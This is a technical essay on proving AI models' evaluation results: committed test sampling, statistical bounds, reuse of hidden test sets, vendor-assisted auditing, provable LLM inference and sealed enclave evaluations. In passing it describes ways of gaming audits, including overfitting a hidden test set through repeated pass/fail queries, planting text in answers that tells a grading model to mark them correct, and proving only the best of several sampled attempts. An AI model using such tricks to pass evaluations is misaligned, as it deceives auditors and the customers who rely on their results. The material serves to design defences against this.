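A model's expected loss on new cases equals its training loss plus the generalisation gap. Tan and colleagues can prove that a simple model's training loss is almost as low as possible, but their proof doesn't bound the gap. Directional sharpness is evidence about the gap, but a score of 1.1 doesn't convert into an amount of loss. A verifier therefore couldn't add that score to a proved training loss of 0.10 to bound the expected loss on new patients.

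A test score measures both parts together, on particular records. The language-model audit by Liang and colleagues takes this approach. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) counts this as proof of training, although the proof covers no training steps, so a buyer who receives a "proof of training" should ask what it proves.

The choice of test records matters just as much, because a trainer could truthfully prove either that further training helped a model or that it hurt, depending on the records used. Liang and colleagues cite results in which further training on biomedical text cut a model's loss on unseen biomedical text from 1.32 to 0.99, but raised its loss from 1.19 to 1.63 on the kind of text it had originally learned from.

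## From one test set to new data

A proof that a model got 9,900 of 10,000 test cases right is a proof about those 10,000 cases. A hospital that buys the model cares more about its population error, which is the model's expected error on new cases from the distribution that the test set came from. For a model h, a test set S of n cases and a distribution D, the two quantities are

sample error: ℓ̂(h) = (number of cases in S that h gets wrong) / n

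population error: ℓ(h) = probability that h is wrong on a new case from D

The sample error is a good estimate of the population error if the vendor built the model without knowing S, but otherwise the two may be unrelated. For example, a lookup table of the test answers has zero sample error, and no cryptographic check can reject it, because the claim about S is true. Luck and colleagues showed that a model could pass an audit with over 99% accuracy on a test set known in advance, yet score below 30% on new cases from the same distribution.

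They also examined nine published schemes for proving accuracy, fairness or privacy, and judged six to be at least partly exposed to this problem. Three of the six are the accuracy proofs for decision trees, convolutional networks and ezDPS, whose papers don't specify when the vendor sees the test data and suggest using public datasets. In the other three, which concern fairness or private training, the vendor supplies the data that the proof relies on. The three schemes they found not to be exposed are the deposit protocol by Kang and colleagues and two fairness systems that keep checking the model's answers to real customers. These schemes still prove something only about the cases they cover.

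### Commit, sample, prove

The remedy that Luck and colleagues propose is mostly a matter of order:

1. The vendor commits to its model and sends the commitment to the auditor.
2. The auditor draws n fresh cases from D and sends them to the vendor.
3. The vendor proves in zero knowledge that the committed model's error on those cases is within a stated limit.

Any sound accuracy proof can serve as the last step, including the decision-tree scheme from 2020. ZKPoT follows the same order in its first round. The vendor can still train the model however it likes, but it can't fit the model to cases that nobody has drawn yet.

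The limit needs some slack, because the sample error varies by chance. Let t be the population error that the auditor is aiming for and δ a margin. The protocol then involves three conditions:

| Condition | Meaning | With t = 5% and δ = 2% |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ(h) ≤ t | An honest vendor with this model should pass | Population error of at most 5% |
| ℓ̂(h) ≤ t + δ | What the vendor proves | Sample error of at most 7% |
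| ℓ(h) ≤ t + 2δ | What the auditor can conclude from a pass | Population error of at most 9% |

In a threshold proof with 10,000 test cases, the vendor passes if its model gets at most 700 wrong, and the auditor doesn't learn the exact number. A model with a population error of 5% or less has a chance below 0.001 of failing, and one with a population error above 9% has a chance below 0.001 of passing.

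### Where the bound comes from

The guarantee rests on Hoeffding's inequality, which Kang and colleagues used to choose their sample sizes. To derive it, let Xᵢ be 1 if the model gets case i wrong and 0 if it gets it right, and let p be the population error. The vendor fixed the model before the auditor drew the cases, so the Xᵢ are independent and each has mean p. The sample error is at least δ too high when the sum of the differences Xᵢ − p is at least nδ. For any positive number s, that is the same as

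e^(s × Σ(Xᵢ − p)) ≥ e^(snδ)

A quantity that is never negative can reach a given value with a probability of at most its average divided by that value. Because the cases are independent, the average of the left-hand side is a product of n identical averages, one per case. Hoeffding's lemma limits each of these to e^(s²/8) for any quantity between 0 and 1. Putting this together,

Pr[ℓ̂(h) − ℓ(h) ≥ δ] ≤ e^(n(s²/8 − sδ))

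The right-hand side is smallest at s = 4δ, where it equals e^(−2nδ²). The same argument covers sample errors that are too low, and adding the two gives

Pr[|ℓ̂(h) − ℓ(h)| ≥ δ] ≤ 2e^(−2nδ²)

If a model's sample error is within two points of its population error, the model passes if it meets the 5% target and fails if its population error is above 9%. With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.02, the exponent is −8 and the bound is 0.00067.

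Models between 5% and 9% may pass or fail, and one at exactly 7% passes about half the time. Halving δ to one point narrows this band but takes four times as many cases.

Hoeffding's bound holds for every error rate, so it calls for more test cases than necessary when errors are rare. With Herman Chernoff's sharper bound, which uses the error rates themselves, about 2,630 cases would be enough for this example. At the 12.6 seconds per prediction that Qu and colleagues reported for VGG16, proving would take about nine hours instead of 35.

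### Combining the two kinds of error

The statistical argument assumes that the vendor fixed its model at the start. A commitment guarantees this only if the vendor's computing power is realistically limited, so Luck and colleagues have to rule out a vendor that chooses its model after seeing the sample.

The proof runs the extractor from the definition of knowledge soundness on the same commitment with two independent samples. If it recovers two different models, the vendor has broken the commitment. If it recovers the same model, that model cannot depend on the second sample, so the bound above applies. The chance of a false pass is then at most the proof system's error plus 2e^(−2nδ²).

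The statistical part of the error is far larger than the cryptographic part. Reducing it to the usual cryptographic target of 2⁻¹²⁸ would take about 112,000 test cases. An error of 0.00067 is fine for one audit, but if a vendor submits 1,000 bad models, each tested on a fresh sample, this bound guarantees only that the chance that at least one passes is no more than 67%. The auditor should limit the number of attempts or use a larger sample.

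### Fairness and loss

The method also works for demographic parity, a fairness measure that compares how often two groups receive a favourable decision. Both groups' rates have sampling error, so the margins double. The vendor proves a gap of at most t + 2δ, and the auditor concludes that the population gap is at most t + 4δ. The error probability is at most 4e^(−2mδ²), where m is the number of cases from the smaller group. If only 1,000 of 10,000 cases come from that group, a δ of two percentage points gives a bound of 1.8, which is no guarantee. With 10,000 cases from each group, the bound is 0.0013.

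For a loss like the hospital's, the bound requires a cap M on each patient's loss and becomes 2e^(−2nδ²/M²). With a cap of 14 and a margin of 0.02, the auditor would need nearly two million patients to match the error probability in the accuracy example. A cap of 3 and a margin of 0.1 would reduce that to 3,600, but the claim would then be about the capped loss.

All of this assumes that the auditor can draw correctly labelled cases from the population that matters. If next year's patients are older or sicker than those sampled, the guarantee doesn't cover them. The method can't check claims about how the vendor trained the model, such as that it used differential privacy, because those claims depend on training data that the vendor chose.

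### Why the auditor can't use the same cases again

Because the vendor sees every test case in the second step, Luck and colleagues give the auditor three options: collect fresh data for each audit, hide the data with secure multi-party computation, or check the model continuously on customers' queries. But even hidden records, such as the encrypted images in the marketplace that Weng and colleagues designed, become less reliable as a test when they are used repeatedly.

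A vendor can safely test many models on the same data if it fixes them all before anyone draws the sample. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) explains that with k such models, the chance that any score is off by δ or more is at most 2k × e^(−2nδ²). Keeping the same guarantee for 100 models instead of one therefore takes only about 5,800 extra cases. The bound no longer applies when a vendor uses earlier results to design later models, which researchers call adaptive reuse.

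Suppose a hidden test set has 10,000 yes-or-no cases whose correct answers were set by coin tosses, so no model can be expected to do better than 50% on new cases. A vendor submits 1,000 models that answer at random, though each always gives the same answer to the same input. For each model, the vendor learns only whether its accuracy was above 50%. The vendor reverses the answers of the models that fell below, then combines all 1,000 by majority vote into a final model. After the reversals, the individual models are right on about 50.4% of the test cases on average. The final model is right on about 60% of them, but still on only about 50% of new cases.

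The vendor never saw a record, and a series of threshold proofs with a limit of 50% would have given it all the information it needed. With a fixed limit of 95%, the vendor would learn almost nothing because every random model would fail. A hospital that keeps answering pass-or-fail questions about a company's models therefore risks both its patients' privacy and the fairness of its test set, which gradually declines.

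### Limiting what the answers reveal

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, measure how much reusing a test set can raise the risk of error by counting the sequences of answers a vendor could receive. After k pass-or-fail answers, there are at most 2^k sequences, and each leads to one next model. The statistical bound holds for each of those models separately, so the error probability for the model the vendor submits is at most 2^k times the bound for a single model.

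With 10,000 cases and a two-point margin, ten earlier answers raise the bound from 0.00067 to 0.69. With a five-point margin, the auditor could give 61 answers before the bound passed 0.001. These are worst cases, and an honest vendor would use up a test set much more slowly.

The number of possible histories is much smaller if nearly all the answers are the same. Suppose the auditor answers up to 1,000 questions but stops after the third fail. There are fewer than 167 million possible histories, so each can be described in 28 bits instead of 1,000. With a five-point margin, the error probability stays below one in a trillion. Dwork and colleagues use this idea in SparseValidate, a method that can answer any yes-or-no question about the test set, including whether a model's accuracy reaches a stated level.

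Their other method, Thresholdout, compares a model's average score on the training data with its average on the hidden test data. If the two differ by less than a slightly randomised limit, it returns the training score, so the analyst learns only that the model hasn't overfitted. Otherwise, it returns the test score with noise added and deducts one from a budget. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the test set, as long as the number that draw on the budget grows no faster than the square of that size.

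Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for machine learning competitions. A team receives a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set step. Otherwise, the team sees its old score again. If losses run from 0 to 1 and the step is 0.01, a team can make only about 100 improvements, however many models it submits. With k submissions and n test examples, the Ladder's worst-case error grows with (log k / n)^(1/3), while an ordinary leaderboard's grows with √k. The Ladder's ranking was very close to the official one when tested on submissions from a real competition that had seen little overfitting.

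An auditor could do something similar with threshold proofs by setting each new limit one step below the best loss proved so far. If a model failed, the vendor would learn only that it wasn't a clear improvement. That suits a competition, but not a regulator who needs to know how bad a particular model is.

Later work has improved these guarantees only modestly. Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, added randomness to the Ladder and reduced its error from roughly 1/n^(1/3) to 1/n^0.4. The paper also explains that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can keep its answers even roughly valid for more than about n² arbitrary adaptive questions. For 10,000 test cases, that limit is about 100 million questions, far more than anyone could feasibly prove answers to.

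### Letting the vendor do most of the evaluation

Besides obtaining fresh data, an auditor may have to judge the model's outputs. To find out whether a chatbot's replies are harmful, for example, someone has to read them. In *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026) let the vendor do most of this work, even though the auditor doesn't trust the vendor. An interactive proof of proximity convinces a verifier who looks at only a small part of the evidence that a claim is close to true.

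The vendor claims a value for some rate, such as the share of harmful replies. An honest vendor should usually pass if the true rate is within ε_c of the claim, and any vendor should usually fail if it is more than ε_f away. The tolerance gap is g = ε_f − ε_c. An auditor working alone would need about 1/g² evaluations, because sampling error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size. With the vendor's help, the auditor needs about 1/g evaluations.

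The simplest way to do this is spot-checking. The auditor draws 10,000 fresh cases and sends them to the vendor, who runs the model and marks each reply as harmful or harmless. The auditor checks that the share of harmful replies fits the claim, then evaluates a few randomly chosen replies itself.

Suppose 900 of the replies are harmful and the vendor admits to only 500. It must have marked at least 400 harmful replies as harmless, which is 4% of the sample. The chance that 170 random checks miss all of them is 0.96¹⁷⁰, or just under 0.001. If each reply takes an expert five minutes to assess, the auditor needs about 14 hours of assessment instead of 833. The auditor still has to collect all 10,000 cases, so the method saves the most work when assessing a case takes far more work than collecting one.

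The vendor can also send only the total number of harmful replies instead of every mark, then state how many fall in each half of the sample. The auditor picks one half at random, the vendor splits that half the same way, and they repeat this until one reply is left, which the auditor evaluates. If the total is 400 too low, each run ends at a false mark at least 4% of the time, however the vendor splits the numbers. This shortens the messages when the gap is very small, but it would save nothing here because 10,000 yes-or-no marks take up so little space.

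### What the auditor can't avoid

Couteau and colleagues prove that these numbers are optimal up to constant factors. To see why the auditor needs about 1/g evaluations, take a model for which the vendor's claim is true and change its replies on slightly more than a share g of the cases, so that the claim becomes false. A cheating vendor can respond as if the replies were unchanged. Unless the auditor happens to evaluate one of the changed replies, it sees the same thing as before and has to accept.

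The vendor and the auditor together need about 1/g² evaluations. If fewer were enough, an auditor could simulate an honest vendor and measure the rate without the vendor's help, using less data than is statistically possible.

The auditor's 1/g² fresh cases are also unavoidable for most claims. A dishonest vendor can behave as if the cases came from a different population where its claim is true. The auditor's own sample is the only evidence against this, and distinguishing two rates that differ by about g takes about 1/g² cases, however many rounds of questions the auditor asks.

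The exception is a claim close to 0% or 100%. If the vendor claims that its model never gives a harmful reply, one harmful reply refutes it. If a model gives harmful replies more than 4% of the time, the chance that it gives none in 170 fresh cases is less than one in a thousand. A vendor with a very good model can therefore save the auditor a lot of work by making a very strong claim.

### Generated test cases

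The auditor needs fewer cases if a public program generates them from random numbers. Both sides can then produce any case, so the auditor has to generate only the roughly 1/g cases it checks.

Generated cases also allow a safe form of reuse. The vendor and the auditors first fix the model, the generator and the criteria, and agree that a future lottery draw will supply the random numbers. After the draw, everyone can reconstruct the same test set. The vendor evaluates the model on it once, and any number of auditors can each check the results with about 1/g evaluations. Adaptive reuse isn't a problem, because nobody can change the model or the criteria after seeing the cases. With a gap of four points and a sampling error probability of 0.001, the paper's formula requires about 38,000 generated cases for one criterion and 61,000 for a hundred. Each new version of the model needs a new draw.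 Each auditor must also keep secret which cases it will check until the vendor has sent its answers, because a vendor that knew could put its false marks on other cases.

The result applies to the generated population, which may differ from the real one. If the probability of every event differs by at most τ between the two, the real rate is within τ of the generated one. Rates within small groups can differ by far more. Suppose τ is one percentage point and a group makes up 5% of the generated cases. The rate within that group could differ by up to 2 × 0.01 / (0.05 − 0.01), or 50 percentage points. The protocol doesn't measure τ, so someone has to establish it separately, which may require a lot of real data.

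### When the two sides disagree

Two honest reviewers may disagree about whether a reply is harmful, so a single mismatch doesn't prove that the vendor cheated. Couteau and colleagues assume a known limit on the disagreement. The two sides' scores, which lie between 0 and 1, may differ by any amount on a share ρ of cases and by at most γ on the rest. The average disagreement is then at most

κ = ρ + (1 − ρ)γ

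This reduces the usable gap from g to g − 2κ, because switching from the vendor's standards to the auditor's can make an honest claim look up to κ worse and a false one up to κ better.

Suppose the gap is four points and the reviewers give opposite yes-or-no marks on 1% of replies (κ = 1%). An honest vendor should show a mismatch rate of about 1% at most, while a vendor whose claim is off by more than the allowed amount can't get much below 3%. The auditor accepts if the rate is at most 2%. The disagreement halves the usable gap, so both sides need about four times as many evaluations. If the reviewers could disagree on more than 2% of replies, no protocol would work, however many evaluations the two sides made, because the same marks from the auditor would be consistent with both a true claim and a false one.

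With graded scores, small differences on most cases can add up to a large κ. One version of the protocol therefore counts only differences larger than γ. In an example where the scores never differ by more than 0.1 and the usable gap is 0.01, this cuts the auditor's evaluations by a factor of about 20.

The protocol assumes the limit on disagreement without testing it. The rate it certifies comes from the vendor's reviewers and may be up to κ lower than the rate the auditor's reviewers would find. An auditor who suspects that the vendor chose lenient reviewers could have both teams score a shared set of replies before the audit.

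### What stays visible, and how to hide it

These proofs are not zero-knowledge. The vendor sees the whole sample, and the auditor sees the claimed rate and the model's replies in the cases it checks. In the spot-checking version, the auditor also sees all of the vendor's marks. The auditor must be able to run the model, but doesn't necessarily need to read its weights. The protocol assumes that the vendor doesn't change the model during the audit. Couteau and colleagues consider removing that assumption one of the most important directions for future work, and mention cryptographic proofs as one approach.

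If a program can do the marking, as with accuracy, the tools from earlier sections are enough to build a zero-knowledge version:

1. The vendor commits to the model, and the auditor then sends 10,000 fresh cases.
2. The vendor commits to a secret mark for each case, 1 for wrong and 0 for right, and proves that the marks add up to at most 700.
3. The auditor picks 170 cases at random.
4. For each of these, the vendor proves that the secret mark is what the committed model's answer deserves, without revealing the answer or the mark.

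The auditor learns only that the model passed. At 12.6 seconds per prediction, the proofs for 170 cases take about 36 minutes, compared with 35 hours for all 10,000. As with the sampled proofs for paying buyers, small lies are harder to catch, so a pass shows that the population error is at most about 13%, instead of 9%. Checking 688 cases would lower that bound to 10% and take about 2.4 hours.

Scoring that depends on human judgement is harder to keep secret, because a circuit can't compute that judgement. The auditor's reviewers would have to read the replies they check, so the vendor couldn't hide those replies from them. The vendor could still hide the weights, the other replies and the exact total.

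## Large language models: proofs of inference and sealed evaluations

A threshold proof for a language model has to show that the committed weights produced the answers, and until recently proving this was far too slow for the largest models. In 2024, South and colleagues took 46 minutes to prove one token from a model with 250,000 weights. In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that proves about 110 tokens per second for a model with 400 billion weights. FlashProve handles the part of a threshold proof that takes the most computation, but it doesn't prove the score.

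Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) starts from the problem that customers can't check which model answered them. A routing service might substitute a cheaper model, or an attacker might tamper with the reply. Pogorelec (2026) points out in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that evaluators can't confirm that the model they tested is the one customers get. Сизов (2026) writes in *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту* that a company could also use a more expensive model to inflate its results, and that neither Anthropic nor any other lab plans to deploy FlashProve.

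### How FlashProve ties a reply to a model

The provider first encodes the weights with added redundancy, so that a few random checks can expose a change. In a simplified version, the weights 3 and 5 become the values of the line 3 + 2x at x = 0 and x = 1, and the provider extends the line to 7, 9, 11 and so on. Changing the 5 to a 6 turns the line into 3 + 3x, so the later entries become 9, 12 and 15. The provider then hashes all the entries into a tree, much like the commitment to a decision tree, and publishes the root as the commitment to the encoded weights.

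To prove a reply, the provider runs the model again and records every matrix product, rounding step and non-linear function. It encodes this record too, and random checks test whether the steps follow from one another and from the committed weights. Hashes determine the positions to check, so the customer doesn't have to take part. The system relies on hash functions throughout, and Anthropic says it should withstand quantum computers (Razzaq, 2026, *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*).

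Each check can reveal a little about the weights unless the provider mixes in random numbers. *Sable* (2026), developed at the same time as FlashProve, doesn't do this and could leak secret weights after about 20,000 proofs, so it suits only models whose weights are public. One FlashProve commitment takes about 39 minutes to make and covers about 16 million requests. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a follow-up design for commercial services, keeps every value that depends on the weights inside the proof and applies a new mask for each proof. Its zero-knowledge guarantee therefore doesn't weaken as the provider reuses the commitment.

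### The test on Llama 4 Maverick

Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta, using weights that a third party had compressed to 4 bits each. Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model. In some layers, a small router sends each token to one of 128 blocks of weights, called experts, and every token also passes through a shared expert. Only about 17 billion of the 400 billion weights are active for any token, and the work of proving grows with the number of active weights.

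The proof also shows that the router picked the right expert, without revealing which one. Without that check, a provider could steer a reply by sending tokens to the wrong experts while still using the committed weights. The model's architecture is not secret.

*17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (孙, 2026) gives the fullest account of the headline speed. Each request has a window of 1,024 tokens. Proving 24 requests together took about 223 seconds on one H100, an Nvidia data-centre graphics processor (GPU). That works out at 110 tokens per second, counting every token in the window, including the prompt. In the main test, each proof checked only one output token, and showed that it was the one the committed model scored highest after the prompt.

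Checking every token of the reply took no measurable extra time. If only these tokens count, the speed was 39.1 tokens per second, which implies replies of about 363 tokens per window. Batching matters a lot, because a request proved alone took 58 seconds. Batches of 64 raised the speed to 123 tokens per second, but Razzaq notes that this batch size was unreliable on GPUs with 80 GB of memory.

Proving took 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary prefill, the stage in which a model processes a text all at once. The multiple was 94 when the ordinary system ran at its highest tested load. Generating a reply one token at a time takes more GPU time per token than prefill, so the multiple would be lower for a service that mostly generates text.

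An earlier cryptography paper achieved a similar ratio, which noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* calculates as 75 from two of the paper's timings. FlashProve's bigger advances are in model size and proof size. An earlier system, VerInf, also proved inference on Maverick, taking 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens on a DGX Spark, a desktop machine. Its proof was 93.6 GB and took 17.7 hours to check. FlashProve's proof is 18.78 MB and takes 17 seconds to check on an ordinary processor. Hardware accounts for part of the difference in speed but not for the difference in proof size.

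Claude, Anthropic's own model, helped to build the system, and the team wrote machine-checked proofs of its main security properties in Lean, a language for formal mathematics. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match. The system has a slow verifier in Lean and a fast one in C++, and the two agreed on every test proof. The program that generates the proofs of inference is not formally verified. A mistake in it couldn't make a correct verifier accept a false reply, but it could leak the model's weights.

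### How long would a benchmark take?

A benchmark of 1,000 questions, each taking 2,000 tokens including the answer, would total 2 million tokens. At 110 tokens per second, processing them with a proof would take about five hours on one H100. Reading the same tokens without a proof would take about four minutes of GPU time. But the prototype can't run this benchmark, because it is limited to 1,024 tokens per request. Splitting each question into two requests wouldn't help, because the model would process the second half without access to the first.

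| Benchmark of 1,000 questions | Tokens to process | Time on one H100 | Possible with the prototype? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens each, prompt and reply together | 2 million | 5 hours | No |
| 2,000 reply tokens each, plus prompts in the same proportion as in Anthropic's test | 5.6 million | 14 hours | No |
| One window of 1,024 tokens each | 1 million | 2.6 hours | Yes |

The longer estimates are also optimistic, because they assume the speed stays the same in a longer window. A standard transformer compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling a text's length roughly quadruples that part of the work. Models that reason at length or use tools can produce tens of thousands of tokens for one task. When a model uses tools, a proof of inference doesn't show that a web page or a test program returned the text the model read.

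Checking a thousand proofs is manageable. They would take up about 19 GB, and checking them one after another would take 4.7 hours. But a machine can check a proof on a single processor thread in 21 seconds, so one that could check 24 at once would finish in about 15 minutes.

None of these times is a serious obstacle for an annual safety test. If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, proving even the 14-hour benchmark would cost $42. The delay matters more in everyday use, where the provider sends the reply before the proof, so a customer may already have acted on a false answer.

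### What a threshold proof still needs

FlashProve's verifier has both the prompt and the reply, so 1,000 proofs for multiple-choice questions would work like the bundle of separate proofs that South and colleagues describe. An evaluator could count the correct answers to get a proven score, but a threshold proof would have to hide the individual answers.

Suppose the pass mark is 800 out of 1,000 questions. Each proof could contain a secret mark, 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and show the verifier only a commitment to it. A small final circuit would open the 1,000 commitments, add up the marks and confirm that the total is at least 800 by checking that the total minus 800 fits in eight bits. This circuit would mainly compute about a thousand hashes, which takes far less computation than the model runs. Each proof would also have to identify the question it covers, because otherwise the provider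 could answer one easy question a thousand times.

A circuit can grade a multiple-choice answer by comparing it with the key, or a final number by comparing it with the correct one if the answer follows an agreed format. Free text needs judgement, which a second language model could provide inside the proof. It would read the question, a reference answer and the reply, then output a single token for "correct" or "incorrect". This is close to what FlashProve's main test already proves. Proving 1,000 verdicts from a model like Maverick would take another 2.6 hours if each fitted in one window.

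The proof would show that the grader gave those verdicts, but not that they were correct. A provider that knew the grader in advance could train its model to write answers that the grader scores highly, or even to insert text telling the grader to mark the answer correct. The provider should therefore commit to its answers before the evaluator reveals the grader. People would still have to mark a sample of the answers to find out how often the grader is wrong.

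The audit by Liang and colleagues avoids the problem by measuring loss on a fixed text. The next word in the text is the right answer, so the model doesn't have to write anything that needs grading. Their design treats OPT, Llama, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-Coder as variants of one architecture, so the same protocol can cover all four. A threshold version would keep the score secret and add a comparison with the threshold. *FlashProve-Next* is also a useful step because it recalculates the model's raw outputs inside the proof, and a loss calculation starts from those outputs. However, a low loss on a text doesn't show that a model gives safe or useful replies.

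Language models usually pick each token at random, according to the probabilities they calculate. If the provider controls the random numbers, it can run each question several times and prove only the best attempt. A model with a 60% chance of answering a question correctly would have a 99% chance of getting it right at least once in five attempts. Every proof would still be valid, because the committed model did write that reply.

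The simplest remedy is to require the highest-scoring token every time, as the Maverick test did, though customers may not use the model that way. Alternatively, each side could contribute a random number, as with the noisy loss. A hash of the two numbers, the question number and the position in the reply would then determine each choice of token, and the circuit would check that the provider made that choice.

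Fixing how tokens are chosen doesn't guarantee that a commercial service would give the same replies. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that services return varying answers even when set to pick the highest-scoring token. Computers round decimal numbers at each step, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. If two tokens have almost equal scores, that difference can change which one is picked, and the rest of the reply may then change too.

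FlashProve avoids this inside the proof by using whole numbers, but the score then applies to the quantised model. As with smaller networks, the simplest fix is to serve customers the same version.

A provider could hide the prompts and replies from the public by making them secret values in the proof and publishing commitments to them, but it would have to read the questions to make the proof. Hiding them from the provider would require secure multi-party computation. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) shows that this kind of computation can also provide some evidence that the right model ran. On one pass of Llama-2-7B, the paper's method was about 15 times faster than the best zero-knowledge proof available for comparison, though its guarantees are weaker.

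### A test that neither side can read

Google DeepMind used a different method to keep test questions secret in a pilot announced in August 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a test in which the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights and Google couldn't see the test prompts. The weights and prompts both went into an enclave, a sealed area of a computer's processors and memory that is meant to be unreadable even to the machine's owner.

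The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Google calls it frontier-class, a generous description of a small, inexpensive model from 2025, but its weights are a trade secret. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on outside audits of AI companies, tested it with unreleased prompts from the benchmarking consortium MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested it with its own prompts.

The enclaves ran on GPUs in Google's cloud. PySyft, open-source software from the nonprofit OpenMined, managed the submission, approval and running of each side's files. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* adds that the model's responses were also hidden from Google. Otherwise, a developer could guess many of the questions from the answers.

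Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute had tried a similar arrangement in 2024, using the old model GPT-2 and part of a public biology dataset. Because neither was secret, the trial could test the software but not whether a company would trust it with valuable weights. The 2026 pilot shows that a large developer and two outside evaluators were willing to trust it. Neither announcement gives the model's scores, so they don't show whether hiding the prompts changed the results. A comparison with a public benchmark of similar difficulty would be more informative, since a model that had trained on the public questions should do worse on the hidden ones.

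### What the hardware vouches for

The evaluator can't look inside the enclave, so it relies on attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about the software it is running. A typical test works like this:

1. The chip maker builds a secret signing key into each processor.
2. When the enclave starts, the processor hashes the software that it loads and signs the hash.
3. The developer and the evaluator check the signature against the chip maker's certificate, and compare the hash with that of the software they agreed to run.
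4. If everything matches, each side sends its encrypted files, along with a key that only this enclave can use.
5. The software runs the test and releases only the agreed results.

A matching hash shows which program is running, but the program may still be harmful. It could copy the weights into the results file, for example, or send the prompts to the developer. Both sides therefore need to inspect the software, or trust someone who has, and limit what can leave the enclave.

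They also have to trust the chip makers and the physical security of the machines. noze notes that the protection Nvidia claims for the H100 doesn't cover sophisticated physical attacks. In the pilot, Google both developed the model and ran the cloud service, so the prompts were inside machines that Google controlled. An evaluator with more sensitive material, such as questions about biological weapons, might prefer machines at a neutral site, but the developer would then have to trust that site with its weights.

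Software attestation also doesn't show that the developer loaded the model it sells. A substituted model would be detectable only if the enclave signed a commitment to the weights along with the score.

### Choosing between a proof and an enclave

| | FlashProve | Double-blind pilot |
|---|---|---|
| GPU time | 72 to 94 times that of ordinary inference | Probably close to that of ordinary inference |
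| What users must trust | The cryptography and the verifier software | The chip makers, the enclave software and whoever controls the machines |
| Who sees the weights | The provider | The developer |
| Who sees the test prompts | The provider and the verifier | The evaluator |
| Longest request | 1,024 tokens | No special limit from the method |
| Can outsiders check the result later? | Yes, if they have the commitment, prompt, reply and proof | Only if the parties publish a signed report and enough of the software to interpret it |

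For a secret benchmark, the enclave is the better choice today. It keeps the questions from the developer, handles long answers and can run any grading program. Reporting a threshold result takes only one extra line of ordinary code, which releases "pass" instead of the score. The evaluator can also reuse the prompts, as long as the released results don't reveal too much about them.

A cryptographic proof doesn't depend on a secret inside a machine, so it is stronger than a hardware attestation when the parties don't trust the same hardware or when someone may want to check the result years later. Anyone who extracts an attestation signing key from a chip can sign false reports, including backdated ones. The parties can protect an existing report by publishing its hash at the time of the test, but an outsider still has to believe that the key was safe then.

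An evaluator could combine sealed evaluations with proofs of inference. The enclave would run the secret benchmark, calculate a FlashProve-style commitment to the weights it tested, and sign that commitment together with the passing result. Customers could later ask for proofs that their own replies came from the same weights. Proving a reply takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as reading the prompt and reply, so a provider that proved a random 1% of replies would use about as much GPU time on proofs as on reading all the prompts and replies. The provider must not be able to predict which replies will be sampled.
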